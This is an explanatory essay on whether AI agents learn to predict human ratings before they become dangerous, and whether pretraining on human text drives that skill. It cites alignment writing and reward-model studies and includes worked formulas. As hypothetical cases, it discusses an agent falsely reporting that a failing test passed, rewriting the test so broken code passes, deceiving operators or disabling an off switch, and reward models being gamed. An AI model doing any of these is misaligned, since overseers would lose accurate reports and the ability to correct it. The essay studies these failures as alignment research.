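# Does early skill at predicting human ratings depend on pretraining on human text?

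## What the ordering claim says and how it could be tested

Rating prediction is the skill of forecasting the score or preference that a human judge would give to an answer, an action or a plan. The ordering claim is that AI systems will become good enough at this to rely on before they become able to do harm from which humanity could not recover, and early enough for somebody to put the forecasts to use. This claim is taken for granted in much of the writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

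Hardly anyone doubts that a sufficiently capable system would eventually learn to predict human ratings, so the argument is about timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's best-known pessimists, insists that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human will "thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He wrote this in the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay on whether language models should make MIRI more hopeful. Someone replied that the whole dispute is about what AI systems can do before superintelligence.

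Timing matters because if a system can predict what people would object to, developers could train it to heed those objections or build it to check its predictions before it acts. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an agent that works from its estimate of how a person would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did a?", where *a* is the action it is considering. If *a* is a plan to trick that person or disable the off switch, the agent predicts a low rating and drops the plan. Some training proposals put a human judgement of this kind directly into the reward. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the AI safety researcher David Lindner discussed a method that gives an AI one reward at each step for how well it did the task and another for how much sense the action makes to people in the long term. All of this requires the predictions to be good while developers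 can still correct the system.

### Four ways to train a system

Whether the order holds may depend on where a system gets its abilities. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large, mostly human-written collection. If a restaurant review complains of cold soup and a rude waiter and then gives a star rating, the model predicts the text better by putting more probability on one star than on five. Because the collection contains many human ratings, the model can learn to predict them without being trained specifically for that task.

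*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* strengthens whatever behaviour led to a checkable success. For example, a developer might give a model a broken program and a set of tests. The model attempts many repairs, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. No person looks at the repairs, so a fix that programmers would dislike still receives full reward if it passes the tests.

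In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, or by setting tasks for them. AlphaZero, the board-game program that DeepMind presented in 2017, became superhuman at chess this way, using the rules but no human games.

*Synthetic data* is training data made by a model or program rather than by people. For instance, a large language model might write a hundred thousand worked algebra problems to train a smaller model.

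Developers freely combine these kinds of training. A typical language model starts with pretraining, which produces a base model, and may then go through a great deal of outcome-based reinforcement learning, some of it on synthetic tasks. AlphaZero, by contrast, was trained from scratch, starting from random weights rather than a language model. It has no information about human opinion, but this is harmless because it can only play board games. An agent trained in a similar way but with much wider abilities would be worrying.

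### Measuring rating prediction

In the usual test, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the predictor guesses which one they picked without having seen the choice. Its accuracy is the share of guesses it gets right, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

Many such measurements come from reward models, which are models trained on human comparisons to output a score that stands in for a human rating. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that they had already tuned to write summaries, and gave it a new output that produces a single number, *r*, for each summary. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

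$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1.0 higher than B, then $e^{-1.0}$ is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1 divided by 1.37, or about 73%. A difference of 0.70 gives about 67%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

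For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so less probable choices get larger penalties. For the pair with a difference of 1.0, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the person picked A, and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which pushes apart the scores of answers that people reliably rank the same way and keeps the scores close when people disagree.

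The formula can also be used to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among pairs whose scores differ by 1.0, people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A model that is right that often but assigns 99% probability to each prediction is as accurate as one that assigns 73%, but it is much worse to rely on because its forecasts don't show when an agent should stop and ask.

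No predictor of human ratings reaches 100% accuracy, because people disagree with each other. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, the labelers hired to compare summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on 73% of one set of comparisons.

If the raters are interchangeable, an agreement rate of 72% puts the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy somewhere between 72% and about 83%, and the agreement rate alone can't narrow that range. The ceiling is 83% if, for every pair of summaries, 83 raters out of 100 would pick the same one. Two raters chosen at random then agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, while a predictor that always names the majority choice is right 83% of the time. The ceiling is 72% if raters are unanimous on 44% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement is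 again 72%, but no predictor can be right more than 72% of the time.

On summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, the larger reward model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). Individual labels are also noisy. The majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers' own judgements 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. A sensible standard for "good at rating prediction" is therefore that the predictor should forecast a person's judgement at least as well as another competent person would.

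The date of catastrophic ability is much harder to measure, because testing for it directly would be dangerous. A test has to use a lesser dangerous skill as a stand-in, such as breaking into computer networks without help. The cleanest experiment would be to save copies of one system at intervals during its training, give every copy the same human comparisons and the same dangerous tasks, and see which skill crosses its threshold first. The result would still depend on the choice of thresholds, since a lax one for ratings and a strict one for danger would make the ordering claim come out true of almost any system.

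### Three questions inside the claim

Two people can disagree about the ordering claim because they have different predictors in mind. The predictor could be part of the agent, so that the same system devises plans and forecasts how people would judge them, or it could be a separate model that rates the agent. The summarisation work used a separate model, with one network writing the summaries and another scoring them. For an agent trained from scratch, this difference could decide whether the claim holds, because the agent may have learned nothing about human opinion while a language model running alongside it has learned a lot.

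Barnett had something like a separate rater in mind. He argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones with a reliability approaching that of an average person, and that anyone could ask it. He thought this was more valuable than an AI that only understands human values internally, because such an AI might lie or say nothing. One critic in the comments replied that calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good would also get you a human judgement, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others objected that the person on the phone is slow, lacks context and is less clever than the system asking, whereas a language model built into the agent has none of these defects. The comparison therefore fails for a predictor inside the agent, but it still partly holds for a separate rater much weaker than the agent.

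In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to keep Christiano's idea of an agent guided by human approval without IDA, the training scheme Christiano attached to it. Byrnes points out that a powerful agent would probably weigh billions or trillions of plans, far more than any staff of human reviewers could read, and would represent them in terms that no reviewer could follow. For this practical reason, a learned predictor inside the agent has to stand in for the supervisor. The outcome then depends on what happens where the predictor's judgments differ from the supervisor's.

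The predictor's accuracy may also depend on what it has to judge. Summaries of Reddit posts are ordinary material, but a plan by which an AI could do catastrophic harm probably isn't, and the predictor could get its rating wrong. Stiennon and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained a summariser harder and harder against a reward model, and the model's scores eventually ran opposite to what people preferred. Christiano accepts this limit and says that his discussion mostly applies to situations like those the predictor trained on.

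The predictor could also get the rating right when the rating is worthless. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to the supervisor, so even a perfect forecast of the supervisor's opinion wouldn't help the AI judge the idea. Yudkowsky has a darker version, which the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* examines line by line. Human raters make systematic errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict the errors, including high marks for things that only look good. One speaker in the dialogue argues that ratings are already far from what people want in many situations, and that a rating model can be slightly off as long as it is roughly right everywhere. High average accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show that a model is roughly right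 everywhere. A supervisor may be able to object to being lied to without following the physics, but only if someone or something detects the lie.

"Before" can refer to the order of events within a single training run or to the history of AI. In the first sense, a system passes through a stage during training when it predicts ratings well and is still harmless, and its developers can use that stage to shape it. In the second, some AI system predicts ratings well years before any AI system is dangerous. Barnett's point is historical. He guesses that people at MIRI thought specifying human values would be so hard partly because they expected AI to understand language only just before it reached general human-level ability, too late to help. He also quotes a writer on MIRI's side admitting that neither Yudkowsky nor the writer had predicted language skills like those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

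For ordinary answers, language models have largely settled the historical version of the claim in its favour, but they have not settled the version about a single run. A new agent trained from scratch starts from random weights, so the existence of chatbots gives it no knowledge of people. A system that begins with pretraining, by contrast, meets human judgements in its training text before it practises anything by trial and error.

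The easiest version of the claim to defend is that separate raters could predict ratings of ordinary answers before any AI was dangerous. Christiano's kind of agent needs a much stronger version, in which the agent itself can predict objections to novel and dangerous plans before its own training makes it dangerous. Evidence for the first version gives little support to the second.

Views differ on whether early skill at predicting ratings depends on human text. Christiano thinks judging a plan is easier than making one, so an agent able to devise a dangerous plan would already find it easy to predict the objections, whatever it was trained on. Another view is that the skill comes early because of pretraining on human text, and that an agent that got its abilities from self-play or outcome-based reinforcement learning could become dangerous while still predicting ratings badly. A third view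 is that any sufficiently capable agent will learn to predict people, and that human text affects whether the agent heeds an objection it predicts or works out how to keep anyone from raising it.

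## The view that judging a plan is easier than making one, whatever the training data

Christiano published *Corrigibility* in June 2017, a year before OpenAI's first GPT model, so his argument doesn't rely on anything a chatbot learns from human text. He thinks that reading a description of a plan and saying whether it misleads somebody is objectively easier than devising a strategic deception. An agent that can devise the deception should therefore be able to predict that its overseer, the person who supervises it, would object.

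The predictions don't have to be very accurate for this to work. Christiano thinks even a crude model of people is enough to predict that someone who presses the off button wants the machine to turn off, and that people dislike it when a machine lies to them. It is also enough to predict that the overseer would like the agent to have a better model, so an agent that heeds its rough predictions will accept corrections to them. He expects the predictions to improve, because a smarter agent is less likely to misjudge its overseer. If systems in the near future predict people well enough, their superintelligent successors should too. This assumes the successors learn at least as much about people as their predecessors did, which may not be true of a new agent trained from scratch.

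The argument still assumes that the agent learns from some human judgements. Christiano's agent is trained on its overseer's answers, and when he limits his claim to situations like those in training, he assumes that the training included such answers. For unfamiliar situations he hopes to rely on adversarial training, in which someone searches for cases the predictor gets wrong and trains it on them. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that a capable agent needs only a small number of human judgements to learn to predict ratings well, and that it matters little whether its other abilities came from human text, a simulator or games against itself.

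### Why a short answer can need a long rule

The view sounds obvious in everyday examples. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs in it. He would struggle to find the bugs himself, but he could fairly easily confirm one that a second model pointed out. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) guesses that much of Christiano's optimism comes from a broad intuition that solutions are generally easy to check. Some readers disputed the guess. A comment on the essay traces the intuition to problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as a sudoku that may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Examples drawn from NP will always show that checking is easy, because a problem has to be easy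 to check to belong to NP.

A sudoku also comes with its rules printed above the grid, whereas an agent predicting a human rating has to find out the rules, which are in someone else's head. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that calling this judgement easy is very anthropocentric. People can easily tell what would upset others because they know a great deal about people, and they hardly notice that they are using that knowledge.

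The fullest version of this worry is in *Value-laden*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. It calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose an AI finds one cancer cure that raises a hormone by 5%, which hardly matters, and a second cure that raises serotonin by 5%, which noticeably changes the patient's mood. People would call only the second side effect important, but the AI couldn't tell that from the chemistry alone. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Humean degree of freedom*, observes that anyone who asks an AI to list the "important" effects of an action is asking for a calculation that depends on their own preferences. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* says that a smart enough AI would learn general relativity from the world without help, but that somebody has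 to specify the borders of a value-laden concept separately.

Christiano denies that the objection applies to deception. He thinks any kind of mind would find it easy to tell whether a person is being misled, at least compared with planning to mislead them.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but the rule that produces the answers can be enormous. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts about a plan could affect whether an operator objects. There are then

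$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible situations. If the operator's reactions followed no pattern, an agent would have to learn the reaction to each situation separately, which would take about a million answers. Now suppose that the agent already has a million candidate rules, one of which is correct, and that each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Twenty answers are then enough. Whether a few human judgements will do depends on whether the agent already has something close to the right rule by the time it sees them.

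### A false test report

Suppose an agent is repairing software, the last test fails, and the agent considers telling its operator that the test passed. If it considers this because it expects the operator to believe the report and release the program, it already represents the true result, the operator's false belief, and what the operator will do because of that belief. It can tell that the plan misleads the operator just by comparing that belief with the result. It still has to learn that operators object to being misled, but a handful of ratings could be enough. Christiano's argument seems right when the agent's deception relies on being believed.

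The agent does have to predict the right reaction. Byrnes uses a distinction that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, drew in 2018. One kind of agent tries to get a good evaluation from a person later, while the other judges its plan by how the person would evaluate it now. The operator who reads the false report will be pleased with it, but would object if told of the plan beforehand. Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who prides himself on his honesty and admires Hugh. A successful trick might impress Hugh later, but while planning it Alex imagines Hugh as he is now, appalled by the trick, and this puts Alex off.

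Small changes to the example make the judgement much harder. The test might fail at random, and the operator might have said last week to treat it as passed. If the agent reports that it passed, the report is literally false but the operator doesn't mind. The agent could also rewrite the test so that the broken program passes, and then report that the test passed. The operator would be furious, even though the report matches the log. An agent that only compares reports with logs gets both cases wrong. To get them right, it has to know what the test is for and what the operator will conclude from the word "passed", which it can't learn from the program.

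An agent could also mislead the operator without having any model of the operator. An agent trained from scratch might learn to output "passed" because the episodes in which it did so ended in reward. It would mislead the operator just as effectively, but it would have no representation of the operator's belief to compare with the test result. Christiano's argument is about actions that an agent considers precisely because they are manipulative, so it doesn't cover this case.

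Arbital suggests a partial solution. A broad category can be simpler than a value-laden category within it, so it may be easier to have an AI minimise all side effects, and check the remaining ones with a person, than to teach it which ones are bad. In this example, the agent could ask its operator about every edit to a test and every mismatch between a report and a log. The operator would have to answer some silly questions about the unreliable test, but would catch both the false report and the rewritten test. This reduces how much the agent has to know about people, though someone would still have to realise that it should ask about edits to tests.

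The size of the plan matters too, because Christiano's claim is about an agent that has a description of the proposed course of action. One sentence is enough to describe the false report, but some plans are far larger. In a written discussion from late 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful than he is, Yudkowsky gives the example of megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that place trillions of atoms, which no human could check. He complains that optimists picture something like this when asked how powerful an AI would be, but picture a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it would be. People can make the same switch when they claim that judging a plan is easier than making one. If the agent wrote the instructions in order to deceive someone, it can describe the deception in a sentence, and the judgement is easy again, but if the harm is a side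 effect that the agent never represented, working out an accurate description is most of the work of judging the plan. Shah's partial reply is that if humans carry out the AI's plans, a plan can only cause extinction if it is complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads, which raises the level of intelligence at which such a system becomes dangerous.

The part of the anthropocentrism objection that still holds is mostly that an AI needs data about people. No amount of studying the universe will make an AI care about what people care about. But whether a particular operator would object is a fact about that operator, just as a drug's effect is a fact about the liver, and an agent can get better at predicting it by studying operators. An agent that hasn't read what people write would need some other way to study them.

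### Learning about people by dealing with them

An agent that works among people will do better if it can predict them. Knowing what people want helps it bargain with them, persuade them to lend it equipment, or stay out of their way. In the comments on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one reader argues that an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour will represent human values fairly explicitly, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation. The same reader expects a good predictor to also represent the values that people profess but fail to live up to, since people use these to understand themselves. Similarly, it is easier to predict students' mistakes on a mathematics problem if you know the right answer.

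Children, for example, know what makes their parents angry long before they can read. Byrnes thinks that the kind of pride Alex takes in his honesty grows out of a lifetime's experience of other people's approval, and people can have that experience without reading.

Children have advantages that an agent trained from scratch lacks, though. A child has the same kind of brain as its parents and can ask how it would feel in their place. Byrnes also hypothesises that human brains have an innate reward connected with approval. The speed at which children learn is therefore a poor guide to how soon an artificial agent would learn the same thing. A different kind of learner might still manage it with more evidence. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay thinks that one could learn to predict an extraterrestrial species' values, and what it considers ethical, without any of the mental machinery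 one uses to reflect on oneself.

A more serious problem is that the agent learns about the reactions that affect its success, and objections may not be among them. A delivery robot that edges into pedestrians can learn that they step aside without learning that they resent it. The problem is worse for the software agent, because an operator who believes its false report is satisfied. The agent sees how operators react to being lied to only when they find out. If they discover enough lies during training, the agent can learn that they object once they know, which is the prediction that Christiano's agent needs. If most lies succeed, the agent gets a lot of practice at deceiving people and very little at predicting what they would think of the deception. It could then become good at deceiving people before it can predict their objections, which is the reverse of the order this view predicts.

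Practice with people is also slow. AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself, and human volunteers could not take part in that many conversations or negotiations. Developers would probably have to simulate the people, and the agent would then learn only what the simulation's makers knew and thought to include. An agent whose work involves no people would not learn about them this way, although it may still acquire dangerous skills that require little knowledge of people.

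### Whether different learners find the same concepts

In the remaining route, the agent needs no practical reason to care about objections. Wentworth (2020) argues in *Alignment By Default* that the world favours some concepts over others, so that very different learners should end up with the same ones, possibly including the concept of what people value.

He starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. It would predict everything about the trees, but there would be no simple way to identify which part of the model is a tree. By contrast, many neural networks trained to predict things have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. This happens with various designs and data sets.

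Wentworth's explanation is that most details about a tree make no difference to anything far away. Noise in the air between the tree and an observer wipes out any trace of where each molecule was. "Tree" summarizes the information that still matters at a distance. A learner with limited capacity can't keep track of all the molecules, so it learns the summary instead. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction if it doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as far away. Because noise and distance are features of the world, different learners should learn much the same summaries.

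He thinks that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If he is right, such a system already has something close to the right rule before it sees any ratings, and a few ratings might be enough to identify it, as in the twenty-answer case above.

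Predicting ratings is a less demanding goal than Wentworth's. He wanted a way to make an AI pursue human values, and he worried that a system trained on human feedback would learn to model the process that produces the feedback, including its quirks, instead of the values behind it. That would be bad for his purpose, but modeling that process is what a rating predictor should do.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's concepts of human values would match ours. In a comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects its concepts about actions to differ more from ours, and its "reflective" concepts to differ most. Reflective concepts are those whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI with nothing like effort may lack. He considers both human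 values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right that AI concepts will be fundamentally alien in the places that matter. Wentworth has also become less sure since 2020 that human values are a natural abstraction, though he remains confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions.

The point about reflective concepts counts less against rating prediction than against Wentworth's original hope, because an AI can learn what humans find easy to understand without finding anything easy or difficult itself. Similarly, a biologist who has never hunted by echo can work out which moths a bat will find easy to catch.

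This route requires exposure to people. Wentworth expects a good predictor to represent human values because it has to predict the parts of the world that contain humans. Networks with a neuron for trees had trees in their training data. An agent that trains in a simulated machine shop with nobody in it has no humans to summarise, and it won't learn even a very natural abstraction if it never needs it. Agreement between separately trained networks is also weak evidence here if they all learned from photographs and text that people produced, because the human-made data could explain the agreement as well as the structure of the world could. A better test would compare a language model with an agent that had watched or dealt with people but never read anything they wrote, to see whether both sort plans into acceptable and unacceptable in the same way.

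The comparison would have to include odd cases, because two networks could agree about every oak and still disagree about petrified trunks and plastic Christmas trees. In a more troubling example from Arbital, programmers teach an AI the category "person" with examples such as rocks, shoes, cats and three named humans. The AI then encounters a brain that somebody has frozen in the hope of reviving it. By many simple measures the brain is more like a rock than like any of the three humans, yet the programmers would want the AI to take great care of it. A rewritten software test presents a small version of the same difficulty, which could be much greater for a plan that no AI has tried before.

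### What the view predicts for an agent trained from scratch

Suppose developers run the experiment with saved copies on an agent of this kind that learns to work among people. They train each copy on the same few hundred human judgements of described plans, then test it on plans it hasn't seen. If the view is right, later copies should learn more from those judgements than earlier ones, even though none of them has read anything. By the time a copy can deceive its testers on purpose, it should predict their objections to simple lies far better than chance. The agent should take longer to predict judgements correctly in cases like the rewritten test. If a copy could reliably fool people but, after training on those judgements, predicted their objections to simple lies no better than chance, that would be strong evidence against the view.

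The prediction is much less comforting for an agent that has never dealt with people or seen a human judgement. It should start out no better than chance at predicting ratings, however good it is at engineering or planning. Christiano's argument gives reason to hope that it would learn quickly once it was shown some ratings, but that would have to happen before it became dangerous in a way that didn't require understanding people.

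## The view that human text is what makes rating prediction come early

Language models can learn to predict ratings from fairly few human judgements. On the second view, they can do this because pretraining has already taught them most of what a rating depends on. An equally capable agent that had not been trained on human text would need far more judgements, and might become dangerous before it got them.

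People often write down what they think of each other. If a post on a tenants' forum describes a landlord who kept a £900 deposit over a scratched door, most of the replies will be angry. On a landlords' forum, the same story might get advice about photographing the door next time. To predict both threads, a model has to work out what the landlord did, who is commenting, and what that sort of person approves of, and it needs the same knowledge to predict a rating.

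After pretraining, a model can imitate the opinions of many kinds of people, but it has no indication of whose opinion a developer wants. A small set of labeled comparisons can provide that indication. If the labelers prefer summaries that don't invent facts, the model only has to learn that preference from their choices, not what an invented fact is.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started their reward model from a language model because a reward model needs to understand language. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives much the same reason why developers still do this.

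### How many labels a learner needs

Twenty answers were enough in the earlier example because each one eliminated half of the remaining rules. Real comparisons are rarely so well chosen. A standard result in learning theory covers examples that arrive at random. It assumes a finite set *H* of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and a learner that picks any rule consistent with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases if the number of labels is at least

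$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05. With 2²⁰ candidates, the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 340 labels. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the numerator is 693 + 3, which gives about 14,000 labels.

The bound holds because a rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has less than a 95% chance of matching any one random label. Its chance of matching 340 in a row is below 0.95³⁴⁰, or about one in 37 million. Even with a million such rules, the chance that any of them matches all 340 labels is under 3%.

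On this view, pretraining moves a learner from something like the 14,000-label case towards something like the 340-label case. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many candidate rules pretraining leaves open. Human labels are also noisy, so no rule will fit them all. Under the usual version of the bound for noisy labels, measuring every rule's error rate to within five percentage points takes about 3,500 labels with 2²⁰ candidates and about 139,000 with 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

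Pretraining on human text would help by giving more weight in advance to rules that resemble human judgement, though strictly it doesn't remove any rules. A network with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each stored in 16 bits, has about 2 to the power of 107 billion possible settings. If every setting counted as a candidate, the bound would be about 1.5 trillion labels. Networks need far fewer because training finds some rules much more easily than others. Another version of the bound accounts for this by replacing ln|*H*| with ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the weight the learner gives the right rule in advance. If *p* is one in a million, about 340 labels are enough, however many other rules exist.

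Networks that start from random weights also learn many tasks from far fewer examples than the crude count implies. So if a model needs few labels to predict human ratings, that doesn't prove that pretraining on human text is the reason.

### What reward models have needed in practice

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They showed people four continuations of a book passage and asked them to choose the most positive one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. Five thousand choices were enough to train a useful reward model for each task. When the researchers trained GPT-2 against these reward models, people preferred the result to the original model's text 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead hardly helped. People preferred the resulting text to the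 5,000-choice version only 52% and 53% of the time. These figures don't directly measure the reward model's accuracy, but the writing would hardly have improved so much if the reward model's predictions had been no better than chance.

Training for summarisation used 60,000 human choices, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model predicted the labelers' choices partly by learning that they favoured copied text.

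In later work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, the full increase in data (three doublings) adds about 3 points, and the full increase in model size (more than six doublings) adds about 11.

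This fits the view that a model's existing knowledge matters more than the number of labels. But all seven models had been pretrained, so it also fits the explanation that bigger networks learn better from any data.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model, which did about as well as another labeler on news summaries, was also sensitive to small changes. When labelers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, because it had learned to favor longer summaries more than its raters did.

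Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later ran much larger experiments in *WorldPM*. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Both answers in a pair were to the same question, and the researchers labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict these labels.

In a smaller trial, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs and tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. It predicted 62.8% of the users' choices, and a model trained only on votes from the mathematics board predicted 62.9%. One explanation is that the models learned very little about people's tastes from the votes, and that training mostly drew out what they had picked up in pretraining. Another is that mathematicians and chatbot users both like long,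 well-laid-out answers. Wang and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. Early in training, their models correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which people had preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose slowly with more data.

With more votes, models of every size became steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. Only large models learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the smallest model didn't learn to do so on any of the tests. More votes didn't help models predict taste, as measured by Chatbot Arena choices and similar ratings. The researchers think this is partly because people want different things, and partly because some raters reward length, which the models had learned to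 discount. After a correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did predict taste better than the 7-billion one, but more votes still didn't help.

The same project allows a rough estimate of how many labels earlier exposure to human judgements can replace. With about 7,000 comparisons from a new source, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model rejected polished but wrong answers 78.9% of the time. A model trained on the votes first rejected them 86.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for an ordinary model trained on 800,000 comparisons. For Chatbot Arena choices, the votes raised accuracy only from 63.3% to 64.9%, below the 66.2% that the ordinary model reached with 800,000 comparisons. The estimate is rough because the two sets of comparisons differ in kind as well as size. Still, the results suggest that what raters count as a fault carries over from one setting to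 another much better than what they like.

A predictor can also fail because it can't check the answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models four answers to each question, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. The best model overall picked the right answer 98.4% of the time when the wrong ones were off-topic, and 96.7% of the time on questions about safety. It scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 41.9% on those instructions. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which probably do better.

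In most of these tests, the right answer depends on a fact rather than on people's votes. A reward model can correctly predict that a person would object to a stray "u" and still miss the "u" when it appears. Malik and colleagues also found that, on mathematics, reward models built on a small model strong in the subject beat those built on a model ten times larger. A rating predictor therefore needs general ability as well as knowledge of people. Reading human opinions could give a model that knowledge early without giving it the ability to notice flaws in a complicated plan.

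### Why human-like concepts save labels

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested one step of the mechanism more directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and collected human ratings of how moral each was, from 0 to 100. An agent then faced a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly picked an action and learned only that action's reward, which was the human rating with a little noise. The agent practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without learning anything more.

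The researchers gave the agent a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, according to a language model, so the agent didn't develop its own concepts. It used the table to apply what it learned about one action to similar actions. For example, if stealing sweets is close to stealing a car in the table, a penalty for stealing sweets makes the agent less likely to do either. The same penalty makes the agent less likely to buy sweets if the table places buying them close to stealing them.

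The researchers compared tables from about twenty language models with people's judgements of similarity. The closer a table was to the human one, the better the agent's choices and the fewer of them people rated below 50, both during practice and on the new actions. The pattern held for other values such as honesty and fairness. It failed on new actions when the agent had to predict how difficult people would find them, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person. In a control experiment that rewarded the agent for the number of characters in the description, the human-like table was no longer the best. Human-like concepts therefore seem to help only when they match what is being judged.

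In simulations with invented moral scores, Wynn and colleagues scrambled the similarity table by varying amounts. Beyond a certain point, the agent did worse than one that ignored similarities. An agent whose concepts are alien to ours could have the same problem, because each human judgement could mislead it about the next case. But an agent that had learned about the physical world wouldn't have randomly scrambled concepts, and many of its distinctions, such as broken and unbroken, would also be useful for predicting people. The real tables in the study all came from models of human text. The results show that some of these models have more useful concepts than others, but leave open how a model without text would do.

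### Whether next-word prediction already contains a reward

If pretraining teaches so much about ratings, it might be possible to read a rating directly out of a language model, without any labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, offer a proof that this is possible. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. (*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already linked this method to the ordinary training of language models.)

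The proof treats the author of a text as choosing each next word, with some randomness, to earn a high total of some hidden reward. The probability of a word is then proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the total reward the author can expect after choosing that word and α sets the randomness. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the values of *Q* that make the observed text most probable. A language model computes a score for every possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula, and is trained to make the observed text as probable as possible. Since the two problems are the same, the model's scores can serve as *Q*.

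Li and colleagues then convert these scores into a reward for each word and add the rewards up over a whole answer. The intermediate terms cancel, and the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$r(x, y) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and *V* depends only on the prompt, so it makes no difference when comparing two answers to the same question. With α set to 1, putting this reward into the usual preference formula gives

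$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(A \mid x) + \pi(B \mid x)}$$

If the model finds A three times as probable as B, people should prefer A 75% of the time.

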